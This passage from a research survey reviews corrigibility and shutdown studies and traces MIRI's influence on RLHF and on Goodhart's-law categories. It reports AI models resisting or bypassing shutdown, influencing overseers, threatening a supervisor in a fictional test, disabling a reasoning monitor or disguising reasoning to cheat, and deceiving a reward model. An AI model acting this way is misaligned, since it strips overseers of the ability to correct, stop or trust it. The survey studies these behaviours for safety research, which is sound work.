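Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the training carries over to situations the agent has not seen. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds, using PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 multiple-choice questions that described a gridworld in words, and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

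| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

The PPO and A2C agents trained with the new reward were more useful on the test gridworlds than the ordinary agents, although the ordinary agents had done better on the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggested that choosing at random had kept the agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds.

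They then gave the language model 100 questions in which it could get a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer, which would reduce oversight. The model did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after the new training. The new training roughly halved the rate, but 47% is about what an agent would get by tossing a coin. Thornley and colleagues had anticipated the worry that an agent trained to pick run lengths at random might also decide at random whether to resist shutdown. They answered it with the argument about paying to bias a coin, which implies that a neutral agent should almost never choose to influence the overseer in these questions. The 47% result does not support that argument.

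The team's later results are more encouraging. Its forum post, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes the same training for two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. According to the post, Qwen's average probability of doing this was 0.62 without the training and 0.30 with it, while Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The training also cut the share of questions on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice, from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. So the trained models would still influence shutdown fairly often if someone sampled their answers, though it was almost never their most likely choice. All these tests are short and simple, and Cullen and colleagues named more complex agents and environments as the next step.

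The experiments take their problem from the 2015 paper, in which Soares and colleagues showed that agents with certain ordinary-looking preferences have incentives to cause or prevent shutdown. Thornley's proposal avoids these incentives by dropping the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The reward formula and the proof about it don't use the 2015 model, and pressing the button keeps the agent running instead of shutting it down. Cullen and colleagues mentioned a KL penalty for diverging from a policy that chooses at random as another possible way to train neutral agents.

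### Testing the corrigibility transformation

Hudson tested the corrigibility transformation on small agents and, in a looser sense, on language models. The method rewards an agent as if it had refused any change to its goal, and adds a small bonus for accepting the change. In the first gridworld, the agent has to cross two tiles to reach its target, and each tile has a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile represents an approved channel for shutdown commands, which the agent can refuse, and the other represents an unapproved channel. Each tile has a button near the start that disables it. Hudson wanted the agent to disable the unapproved tile, walk to the target and accept a shutdown from the approved one.

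Hudson compared the transformation with four alternatives, training 64 agents for each method. Agents earned 32 points for reaching the target, and two of the alternatives added a reward of 2 or 128 points for accepting shutdown. The table covers the case where the unapproved tile was already off.

| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the approved tile | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
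| Corrigibility transformation | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Ordinary reward | 8% | 0% | 89% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 8% | 0% | 88% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 0% | 89% |
| Agent cannot refuse | 2% | 80% | 70% |

The transformed agents accepted shutdown nearly every time a command came, so they rarely reached the target. When no approved command could come, they always reached it.

Hudson built some agents so that they could not refuse a command, and most of these learned to disable the tile so that no command would arrive. Soares and colleagues had predicted this behavior for an agent that simply switches goals when someone presses its button. Hudson found the same result in a second gridworld, where agents collected fruit and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to change the agent's goal. Where fruit was plentiful, ordinary agents picked about 7.8 fruits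 under supervision per test and refused about 95% of the requests. Agents that could not refuse picked only 0.3 fruits under supervision, so they received few requests.

The comparison with the other methods is less convincing. An agent that gets 128 points for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the target should accept, but these agents did so only 9% of the time. Before the main training, Hudson had given every agent practice runs in which it refused shutdown, and the main training may have been too short for the large reward to reverse this habit. Training was much longer in the fruit gridworld. When fruit was plentiful there, agents accepted 96% of requests with the large reward and 98% with the transformation. When fruit was scarce, they accepted 74% and 95%, respectively.

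For the language models, Hudson used coding problems that no honest solution could pass, and told the models to cheat. A second model monitored their reasoning and would stop them from submitting code if it detected the cheating. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo each attempted 64 problems under three sets of instructions. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 33% for GPT-OSS-120B to 100% for GLM-5-Turbo. Under a prompt based on the transformation, the average fell to 1%. The rate of attempts to disguise reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%, and most of the earlier attempts came from Kimi-K2.5.

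However, the third prompt told the models to behave as if they were going to disable the monitor, but not to actually disable it. The drop to 1% therefore shows mainly that the models followed an explicit instruction. The formal method changes rewards during training, but Hudson did not train these models. Hudson suggested that training would probably make the behavior more robust, but this has not been tested.

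The 2015 paper gave Hudson a set of requirements to meet, and the cannot-refuse agents confirm one of the paper's main warnings. Hudson adapted the first gridworld from a 2017 collection by DeepMind researchers and took the coding problems from the ImpossibleBench benchmark.

### A gridworld and a questionnaire

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Jan Leike and others, 2017) includes a shutdown test in which one tile can interrupt the agent and a button can disable the interruption. Thornley and colleagues report that an agent trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed the interruption, while one trained with A2C learned to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong's theory of safe interruptibility had predicted Rainbow's success. A2C's failure matters for language models because developers usually train them with algorithms like PPO, which are closer to A2C than to Q-learning. The test used Orseau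 and Armstrong's mathematics and took at most the wider problem from the 2015 corrigibility paper.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write large numbers of test questions. Some questions, which they labeled as tests of corrigibility, asked whether a model would agree to a change in its goals. They found that larger models expressed a stronger desire to preserve their goals, and that more RLHF could strengthen a model's expressed desire to avoid shutdown.

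These experiments recorded models' answers to questions, and a model could learn from science fiction how an AI is expected to answer. What a model says about shutdown may also differ from what it does when someone tries to shut it down. The 2015 paper supplied the word "corrigibility" here, but the questions don't involve its utility functions, shutdown button or correction term.

### Shutdown during an unfinished task

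*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, tested whether models would resist being shut down. As Thorstad describes the experiment, the researchers gave thirteen models a list of math problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model learned that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

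OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were asked to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

The main objection is that the first set of instructions was ambiguous. The models had a task to finish, and nobody had told them that shutdown mattered more, so they may have bypassed the script in a misguided attempt to be helpful. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested this explanation on three models in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They clarified the request by explaining that the models could let the shutdown happen by continuing to ask for the next problem. According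 to Thorstad, this eliminated the resistance, as did telling the models that a more capable system was going to replace them. That message should have increased the resistance if a desire to survive had caused it.

Thorstad added that the experiment covered a single task in which nobody would be harmed, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. The same complaint about artificial scenarios applies to a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4, in a fictional company, threatened a supervisor to prevent its own shutdown. People had written the emails that gave the model a motive and a means for the threat.

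Ambiguous instructions are a good explanation for much of this behavior. But a model that keeps working unless someone tells it exactly how shutdown ranks against its task can still cause trouble, because an operator in an emergency may not write careful instructions. This problem should be easier to fix than a desire to survive.

The experiment by Schlatter and his co-authors loosely follows a scenario from the 2015 paper, in which an agent with a goal learns that someone is about to switch it off. They did not need the paper's mathematics to run it. Their test is still closer to the paper's model than most later tests, because the trained models could interfere with the shutdown mechanism.

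### Adding shutdown requests to ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tried to address some of these objections. They took records of AI agents doing ordinary software work, inserted a shutdown request partway through and gave the record to a model to see its response. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a set of conversations between real developers and coding agents. The team collected 63,000 responses from seven models, using 150 tasks or conversations, six kinds of request and ten insertion points.

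Models could also check who had sent the request. The instructions identified a trusted operator, and a model could ask the software running the test to verify the operator's digital signature. Without this option, a model that ignores a shutdown message may do so because it suspects an attack, since attackers do hide false instructions in files and web pages. The team also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. In a separate test, the team planted false shutdown requests in files and data that the models had to read, and stopping was the wrong response.

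The table shows how often each model failed to stop when it should have, and how often it stopped for a false request.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, with check | SWE-chat, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
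| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

With the signature check, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of SWE-bench cases, 3.6% of Terminal-Bench cases and 1.4% of SWE-chat cases. Without it, the rates were usually much higher. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, because the version with the check also told models that shutdown requests were possible and listed the ways to respond.

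The last column shows why a low failure rate isn't enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly every false request. Fable 5 stopped for only one false request, but it ignored almost a quarter of the genuine Terminal-Bench requests when it couldn't check them. The agent in the 2015 model only has to observe whether someone has pressed the button, whereas a language model has to judge from text whether a request is genuine.

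#### Why the models did not stop

Biyani and colleagues had another model classify the reasons the seven models gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious, at 39% of failures. Most of these cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. On SWE-chat, it was that the task came first, at 26%. Some models treated a warning about a nearly exhausted budget as a reason to work faster, although the message told them to stop.

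In SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine, so doubt about who was asking can't explain every failure. These cases were rare, at about 180 of 21,000 responses. The failure count probably overstates the resistance, because in 18.5% of the failures the model agreed to stop and then chose the action for postponing shutdown, which seems more like a mistake than a refusal.

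The team also tested whether the scenarios looked artificial by asking two other models to estimate how likely each record was to be a test. The average estimate was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat it was 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it. Records of genuine use averaged 0.81, so the judges could hardly tell the SWE-chat tests from real work. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about artificial scenarios, though the tested models may have noticed signs that the judges missed.

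#### The part of the problem that remains untested

Biyani and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't test whether a model would try to prevent a shutdown request. A model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Their tests also give the model its goal in the instructions, so they provide little evidence about goals that a model might acquire in training.

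This leaves out the central difficulty of the 2015 paper, whose agent obeys the button once someone presses it but may gain by interfering beforehand. *ShutdownMod* therefore measures a failure that Soares and colleagues' agent cannot have, and none of the failures they proved it would have. Biyani and colleagues cite the 2015 paper for the shutdown problem and for reasons to expect resistance. This is a *passing citation*, because their method would work the same way without it.

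### Corrigibility in developers' documents

AI companies have also written down how they want their models to respond to correction. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that gives high priority to being "broadly safe", which mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development. Claude may disagree, or decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but should not use deception or sabotage, or resist shutdown or retraining.

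Anthropic's aim and reasoning are close to those of Soares and colleagues. It wants the priority to hold even if training has given Claude mistaken values, much as they wanted, in 2015, an agent that accepts correction even if its programmers gave it the wrong goal. But the approaches are very different. Soares and colleagues looked for a suitable utility function and distrusted rules against particular kinds of resistance, whereas Anthropic explains in ordinary language what it wants and why, and trains the model to care about it.

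In a September 2025 version of its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, OpenAI says that a model should not adopt goals of its own, such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown. This resembles Soares and colleagues' second requirement, that the agent have no incentive to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, but OpenAI states it as a rule and doesn't derive it from the model's other goals.

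Both documents use part of the idea of corrigibility, that an AI system should not obstruct people who want to correct it, but neither depends on the 2015 paper's definitions or proofs. Someone could have arrived at that idea without reading about utility functions, since people expect much the same of any machine with an off switch.

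## Influence through shared authors and shared vocabulary

Researchers take ideas from one job to the next and may not cite them. Some of the people who wrote about reflective oracles went on to develop RLHF, so their careers are a good place to look for influence that doesn't appear in citations.

### From reflective oracles to human feedback

In 2017, six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early paper on RLHF. They taught a small simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare video clips of its attempts.

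Four of the six had some connection to the MIRI papers. Paul Christiano had written the first reflective-oracles paper with Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor. He was at UC Berkeley at the time, and Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged MIRI's support for the research. Jan Leike wrote the grain-of-truth paper with Fallenstein and Taylor a year later. Shane Legg co-wrote Everitt and colleagues' 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, which described an agent based on Taylor's quantilizer. In their survey *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei and colleagues had thanked Taylor for discussions and comments. These connections did not bring quantilizers into RLHF in 2017, which suggests that shared authors are not enough to transmit an idea.

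The team ran into the problem that quantilizers address. Leike told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that if people stopped giving feedback too early, the agent drifted into behavior outside the reward model's training data, and the reward model confidently rewarded strange things. In the Atari game Hero, for example, an agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and turn away, because the reward model rewarded shots that looked about to hit.

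Taylor would have limited how far the agent moved from familiar behavior, whereas Leike's remedy was to keep collecting human feedback while the agent learned. When Wiblin asked whether the system could recognize unfamiliar behavior, Leike suggested anomaly detection, which the team had not tried. He described the last part of the method as a regular algorithm that tries to maximize reward. An interview can leave out details, but a method that simply maximizes predicted reward does not use quantilization.

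#### What Christiano and Leike said

Christiano told TIME that RLHF came from his own long-standing interest in what a solution to alignment might look like, for which RLHF was "a very early and natural step", and from work, especially in robotics, on learning reward functions for tasks that are hard to specify. He did not mention MIRI or reflective oracles, though the published interview is short and condensed.

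He has since written that by 2015, the year of the reflective-oracles paper, he already thought the simplest plausible strategy was for people to judge a system's actions and train it on those judgments. He contrasted this with attempts to specify human values or corrigibility formally. This is fairly strong evidence that he saw RLHF as an alternative to much of MIRI's program, even while collaborating with its researchers.

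Logical induction may have affected Christiano's thinking more directly. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session held in 2021, he said that he sometimes found work on agent foundations "helpful in my own thinking about reasoners". He singled out logical inductors, which he used as a source of examples and to help him understand messy systems. He also said that he would have preferred work that attacked the alignment problem more directly, and he warned that his answers were half-baked. This kind of influence would not show up in equations, and it seems more relevant to the theoretical research he was returning to than to RLHF. His paper on heuristic estimators, which also concerns reasoning without proof, came out the following year.

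ML Anthology's list of Jan Leike's publications, *Leike, Jan*, includes six papers from 2015 and 2016 on AIXI and other idealized reasoners, one of which is the grain-of-truth paper. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said he had chosen theory because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, and he wanted to work on something general. Then deep reinforcement learning began to succeed at Atari games and Go, although the little theory that existed suggested it shouldn't work at all. He switched to experiments because he could take existing agents and make steady progress with them.

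Leike still found Marcus Hutter's AIXI useful as a rough picture of an advanced agent that learns a model of the world and plans with it. But he thought he had made a mistake by getting lost in technical details that "don't transfer as much", and he had just described the grain-of-truth result as one product of that period. So the general picture he kept came from AIXI, not from reflective oracles.

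Leike also treated MIRI's research as a separate path. When Wiblin asked about technical approaches to AI safety other than machine learning, Leike named MIRI's agenda and said it would probably require a doctorate in logic or something similar. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and a successor to it, then joined OpenAI in early 2021, where he took over the team that Christiano had led.

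Ideas could therefore easily have spread, but Christiano and Leike named other sources for their work on human feedback, and neither credited reflective oracles in these accounts. Their recollections could be incomplete, but they are consistent with the lack of shared mathematics.

### The four kinds of Goodhart's law

Influence through shared vocabulary is easier to trace than influence through conversation. Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, also wrote *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) with David Manheim. Garrabrant and Abram Demski used that paper's four categories in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

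The history of Goodhart's law shows that tracing ideas by name can mislead. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) attributes the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, to Keith Hoskin in 1996. Most people who repeat Hoskin's version credit only Goodhart.

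The table gives the four categories. The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency*, and the examples about length come from Gao and his co-authors.

| Category | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing high scores also selects for noise | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | Optimization reaches cases where the usual relationship no longer holds | Longer answers are better up to a point, but the reward model keeps favoring length |
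| Causal | The proxy and the goal occur together, but raising one does not raise the other | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the proxy on purpose | A capable model deliberately deceives its reward model |

#### How Gao and his co-authors used the categories

Gao and colleagues credit the classification to Manheim and Garrabrant and organize a section of their discussion around it.

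For the regressional category, they supposed that the proxy score is the gold score X (their stand-in for human judgment) plus independent noise Z. If both follow bell curves with a mean of zero, the expected gold score for a reply with proxy score x is

x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, the fraction is 0.8. A reply that scores 2 on the proxy then has an expected gold score of 1.6, and one that scores 10 has an expected gold score of 8, so a higher proxy score still means a better reply on average. In the experiments, however, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise did not fit their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

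They then used the categories to interpret the two constants in their reinforcement learning formula, d·(α − β·log d), where d measures the distance from the starting policy. They connected α with the regressional effect and β mostly with the extremal one. As they increased the size of the proxy reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β fell smoothly, which they interpreted as the models becoming more reliable on unusual replies.

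The distinction matters when developers retrain the reward model on fresh feedback as the policy moves. Suppose they cover the distance d in k equal stages, with the same α and β each time. Each stage adds (d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)), so the total is

d · (α − β·log d + β·log k)

Four stages therefore add about 1.39·β·d to the final gold score, since the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The extra term does not contain α, so if Gao and colleagues assigned the categories correctly, retraining helps with the extremal effect but not the regressional one. They cautioned that the calculation must break down when the stages become very short.

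Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different curves on their data, though. They chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats of KL divergence, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Neither this work nor the algebra for retraining required Manheim and Garrabrant's categories.

The experiment could not distinguish all the categories. Gao and colleagues expected the causal effect to look like the regressional one in their data, and thought their models were too weak to show the adversarial one. Listing the adversarial case was still useful because it led them to warn that their scaling laws might fail for models capable of manipulating a reward model, and to propose studying this in future work.

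By the test used for the other papers, Gao and colleagues made *technical use* of the classification in their discussion but did not use it in their experiments. Without it, they would have had the same curves and the same prediction but would have had to explain them differently.

Their paper also cites two of the works in passing: Taylor's quantilizer paper, in a sentence about ways to reduce overoptimization, and the 2015 corrigibility paper, in a list of reasons to expect misalignment. They thank Leike for discussion and feedback in the acknowledgements, so here too there was a personal connection as well as the citations. But for best-of-n sampling, the method in the paper closest to quantilizing, they took the KL formula from earlier work at OpenAI.

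#### Other users, other words

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes all four categories as related work, then presents its own case studies of harm from metrics. This is a *passing citation*, but it shows that the classification had spread beyond research on idealized agents within two years.

Other researchers have studied the same problem with different terms. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang modeled a proxy as a goal plus noise and distinguished a "weak" law from a "strong" one. The law is weak when the noise follows a bell curve. It can be strong when the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, and then, among the highest proxy scores, a higher score goes with a *worse* result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classified failures by severity, whereas Manheim and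 Garrabrant classified them by cause. Both the harmless and the harmful case start from what Gao and colleagues called the regressional setup.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the newer terms in its title and cites both earlier papers, so the classification is still being cited even though some of the vocabulary has changed. However, these examples come from a citation search, so they can't show how many researchers use the four categories without credit.

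### Uncredited ideas and noticed resemblances

The best argument that MIRI's influence is understated is that researchers cite theorems and algorithms but seldom cite whoever convinced them that a problem was worth solving. Christiano discussed one such problem on Filan's alignment podcast (2021). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and co-author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, had asked how to get a very powerful AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell without bizarre side effects. Christiano said that he and Yudkowsky broadly agreed that getting such an AI to do what a person wants, even when the task is mundane, is in some sense the core of the problem.

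If Christiano learned to see the problem this way partly through MIRI, then MIRI influenced RLHF in a way that no reference list will show. His remark about logical inductors makes this kind of influence more plausible. He also said in *AMA* that people at MIRI had many ideas they had never really written up, so nobody could cite them properly. But he doubted that these ideas circulated much outside MIRI, which would limit how far they could have influenced anyone without his contacts.

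The influence could equally well be overstated. People who know the MIRI papers are most likely to notice resemblances to them, as some LessWrong users did between quantilizers and KL penalties. A reader who knows control theory will notice KL control in the same method, and a statistician will notice Bayes' rule. The number of resemblances people report therefore depends heavily on what they have read.

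Statements by Christiano and Leike also support this side. Christiano told Filan that he differed most from Yudkowsky in his concern that aligned systems should be as effective as any others. This concern matters less for an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, but it is a good reason to work with the systems companies are already building. Leike's comment that technical details don't transfer is more direct evidence, since he had proved some of the theorems himself.

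Emails, drafts and meeting notes from 2015 to 2017 would be the best evidence for deciding between the two cases, because they would show whether anyone mentioned quantilizers when agents first began to exploit a learned reward. Recollections from after 2022 are less reliable, because by then people had heard others draw the comparison.

Unusual details would also help show influence. A developer might well decide independently to stay near a trusted policy, but is much less likely to come up with the quantilizer approach of limiting every likelihood ratio to 1/q and choosing q by comparing the base policy's estimated harm with the harm they could tolerate. Ziegler and colleagues did not choose their KL targets in this way.

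Researchers could also compare groups that had contact with MIRI and groups that had none. If a method appears only in groups that had contact, influence is more likely. By this test, the evidence for influence is weak for the KL penalty, which Christiano's team got from Jaques and her co-authors. It is also weak for quantilizing itself, which Mishra and his co-authors rediscovered independently, according to Carey. These are only two cases, and although they show that contact was unnecessary, they don't rule out that it had an effect.

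The easiest way to investigate Taylor's influence would be to ask Christiano, Leike and Legg what they would have done differently in 2017 if they had never met her or read her work. They would be answering about nine years later, and their answers would be more useful if each gave them before hearing the others'.
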